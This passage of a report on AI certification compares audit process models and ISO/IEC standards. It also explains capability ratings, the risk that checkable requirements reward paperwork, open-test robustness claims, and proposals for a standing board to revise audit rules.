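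| Addition | Clark | SMACTR | capAI | Frontier workflow | ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A machine-learning project | A product before launch | A high-risk AI system | A whole company | A management system with a stated scope |
| Requirements a company can fail | Mostly questions | The company's own principles | Some of the 40 items | Depends on the criteria chosen for the audit | Yes |
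| Limits | None | No general limits | Set by the company | No general limits | Set by the company under the standard's rules |
| Evidence and sampling | Invented test cases | A document checklist and tests chosen by the auditors | Evidence for most items, but no sampling plan | Access and methods depend on the assurance level | Required audit methods, with samples chosen by the auditors |
| Decision rule | None | The company decides whether to launch | No independent pass or fail | A conclusion with a level of assurance | Major nonconformities block the certificate |
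| Auditors | Advice on skills | An in-house team | A separate department is enough | Proposed rules on independence and accreditation | Detailed rules on competence and impartiality |
| Certificate | None | None | An optional scorecard | A report and public summary | Yes |
| Surveillance and withdrawal | None | None | A date for the next review | Proposed continuous monitoring | Regular visits, with power to suspend |
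| Owner | None | None | Its authors, with no known revision since July 2022 | A proposed oversight body | ISO and IEC maintain the standards, and certifiers run the certification |

Of the four process models, the frontier workflow comes closest to a certifiable standard, but several of its additions are still proposals. It mainly lacks criteria, since Brundage and colleagues found none that were both generally accepted and detailed enough to use. capAI would be easier to convert because it already names the evidence for most of its items, but it would still need limits, a sampling plan, independent assessors and an active owner.

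ISO/IEC 42001 is certifiable even though it lets each company set its own risk thresholds, because an auditor can fail a company that has no risk criteria or ignores the ones it has.

A certification scheme could apply a process model to either the certifier or the developer. If the certifier carried out SMACTR's five stages, it would need the same access as an in-house team, and the scheme might lose SMACTR's main advantage, which is that the developer can stop the product before launch. The scheme could instead require the developer's team to carry out the stages as an internal audit, and the certifier would check whether the team had done so properly. The second approach seems more realistic. ISO/IEC 42001 already works this way, since it requires companies to conduct internal audits.

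### Rating a process instead of passing it

A process model can also support a rating on a scale. The ISO/IEC 33000 series contains methods for assessing how well an organisation performs a process, which it calls process capability. ISO/IEC 33020 has six levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0. Incomplete | The process does not achieve its purpose |
| 1. Performed | The process achieves its purpose |
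| 2. Managed | The organisation also plans and monitors the work and controls its outputs |
| 3. Established | Teams follow a standard process, adapted to each project |
| 4. Predictable | The organisation uses measurements to keep performance within limits |
| 5. Innovating | The organisation keeps improving the process to meet its goals |

Assessors rate how fully the organisation has achieved each level's attributes. Up to 15% counts as "not achieved", above 15% and up to 50% as "partially achieved", above 50% and up to 85% as "largely achieved", and anything higher as "fully achieved". To reach a level, the organisation must at least largely achieve that level's attributes and fully achieve those of every level below.

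For example, suppose the lender scores 90% for achieving the purpose of its data preparation, 70% for managing the work and 40% for controlling the data and documents it produces. It reaches level 1 but misses level 2 because it has only partially achieved one of that level's two attributes, control of the data and documents, so the lender knows to fix that first.

The car industry uses this approach to assess suppliers. The quality management centre of the VDA, the German car industry association, publishes Automotive SPICE, which added five machine-learning processes in version 4.0 in 2023. Four cover requirements, architecture, training and model testing. The fifth, a supporting process, covers managing machine-learning data. An assessor could use it to examine how a supplier selects and controls the images that train a pedestrian detector.

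Ratings suit process models because the same scale works for a bank and a carmaker. A rating can also rise with improvement below the pass mark, which a certificate does not recognise. But assessors arrive at the percentages by judgement, not by direct measurement of something like the share of incomes recorded incorrectly. Two suppliers rated at level 3 may also have detectors that miss very different numbers of pedestrians.

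A capability rating is not a certificate by itself. The customer decides which level is good enough, so one carmaker could accept a level that another rejects. A scheme owner could require a particular level, such as level 2 for data management, but would still have to add the other parts of a certification scheme.

ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, is an international standard about processes, but it is not a certification scheme. It adapts general system and software life-cycle processes to AI, and adds AI-specific ones for data engineering, knowledge acquisition and continuous validation. A developer can use it to organise work from the first idea to retirement, and an assessor could use it to help decide which processes to examine.

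But a certification scheme also needs an assessment method, and ISO/IEC 5338 has no sampling plan, no certificate and no procedure for withdrawing a certificate. This is consistent with the advice in ISO/IEC 17007 to keep such rules out of a document about the object being assessed. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't contain a certification scheme either, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 provide the rules for its certifiers. Somebody could build a similar scheme around ISO/IEC 5338, but would first have to turn its processes into requirements with clear criteria for failure.

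### Do checkable requirements reward paperwork?

The easiest thing for an auditor to check is often whether a document exists. If a standard requires a bias policy, a company can pay a consultant to write one, ignore it, and still pass, while a more careful competitor with poor records fails.

The rule that every requirement must be verifiable can make this worse. Under the Directives, a standard may not specify a product's reliability unless a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. The rule keeps out empty promises, but it also keeps out requirements about risks that nobody can measure yet, even if those risks are more serious than the ones a standard can cover.

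Good drafting avoids some of this. ISO/IEC 17007 recommends specifying results wherever possible. For example, a lender cannot satisfy the income requirement by writing a policy. However, ISO/IEC warns that performance requirements can lead to long, complicated and expensive tests, so drafters who want a cheap audit have a reason to require a document instead.

### Fixed evidence, open tests

One reply is to standardise what the evidence must establish and leave the choice of test open. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. It lists 44 "meta-requirements", which describe what any framework for robustness audits should support.

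The approach starts with a specific claim that identifies the system, the conditions and the acceptable result. A developer who calls an image classifier robust, for example, must specify what that means, such as a minimum accuracy on images with a stated amount of random noise. The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The evidence might be test results, logs or monitoring data, depending on the system and the auditor's access.

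This is a useful answer to the paperwork objection because a general policy on robustness would not support the claim. It also does not force every developer to use the same test, which matters because a method that works for photographs may be useless for a loan model.

Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 of the meta-requirements from 74 studies selected from 2,890 records. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one, and about 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The researchers classified 41 of the 43 as strongly supported. The practitioners' comments led to the 44th, on outside components and suppliers, which did not go through the same rating process.

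The surveyed practitioners consider the ideas relevant, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how effective the meta-requirements are in real robustness audits. A respondent can easily agree that an audit should document its limitations, while a company may have to pay for the extra work. The researchers' search also favoured studies that mentioned practitioners and used interviews or surveys, so it may have missed technical research.

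A certifier could not use the 44 meta-requirements directly to pass or fail a company, because they apply to audit frameworks. A scheme owner would have to turn them into requirements for the company or the auditor. It would also have to limit the developer's freedom to choose an easy claim. A classifier may handle random noise well but fail in fog, and Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence for one condition does not establish robustness in another. For a car's camera, the scheme could require claims about fog, rain and darkness but let the developer and auditor choose suitable tests.

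If the scheme leaves the tests open, two certifiers might test the same camera, one in light fog and the other in heavy fog, and reach opposite conclusions. The scheme would need to set at least a minimum severity for each condition to make their certificates comparable.

### A standing board

Manheim and colleagues go further and want a permanent board to keep revising the audit rules, arguing that fixed rules fail for several reasons. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a connection to an image generator. In early 2023, AutoGPT combined several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits had not tested. A model can also become more dangerous without changing if somebody connects it to a new tool for designing biological agents. And once a standard makes its test questions public, developers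 may train on them, which would make good scores unreliable.

The board would also widen what auditors examine. US aviation assessments, for example, cover employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety culture. A company would find it harder to fake consistent answers from dozens of engineers than to produce a policy. The US Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects drug companies and publishes the results, which gives outsiders a chance to notice a weak inspection.

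ISO has been slow to revise its own guidance, which supports the concern about speed. More than sixteen years passed between the first and second editions of ISO/IEC 17007, and the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 17067 still had no approved successor in May 2026. These examples are not typical, because general advice on certification goes out of date more slowly than a test for AI agents. But an AI test that went even three years without revision could miss several generations of models.

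A board would still need requirements that companies can fail. If an auditor concludes that a laboratory has a poor safety culture, the laboratory will reasonably ask what standard it failed to meet. Frequent revisions could also make certificates hard to compare between years. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn that, as in the drug industry, companies can gain too much influence over the rules and conflicting national standards can raise costs, especially for poorer countries.

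An active scheme owner could do much of the board's work. The draft of 17067 already recommends that owners review their schemes periodically and respond to complaints. Owners can also repeat some of the certifiers' checks without announcing in advance which ones. This would discourage certifiers from accepting tidy paperwork without looking further.

Keeping the stable and changeable parts in separate documents is probably most practical. For the lender, the standard could require accurate income data and define how to calculate an error. The standard's owner could publish the 99% limit and the sampling plan separately, then revise them when better evidence appeared. This fits the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17007, which distinguishes requirements for the object, methods for individual checks and rules for the whole assessment. The owner would still need a steady income and staff who understand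 both AI and certification.
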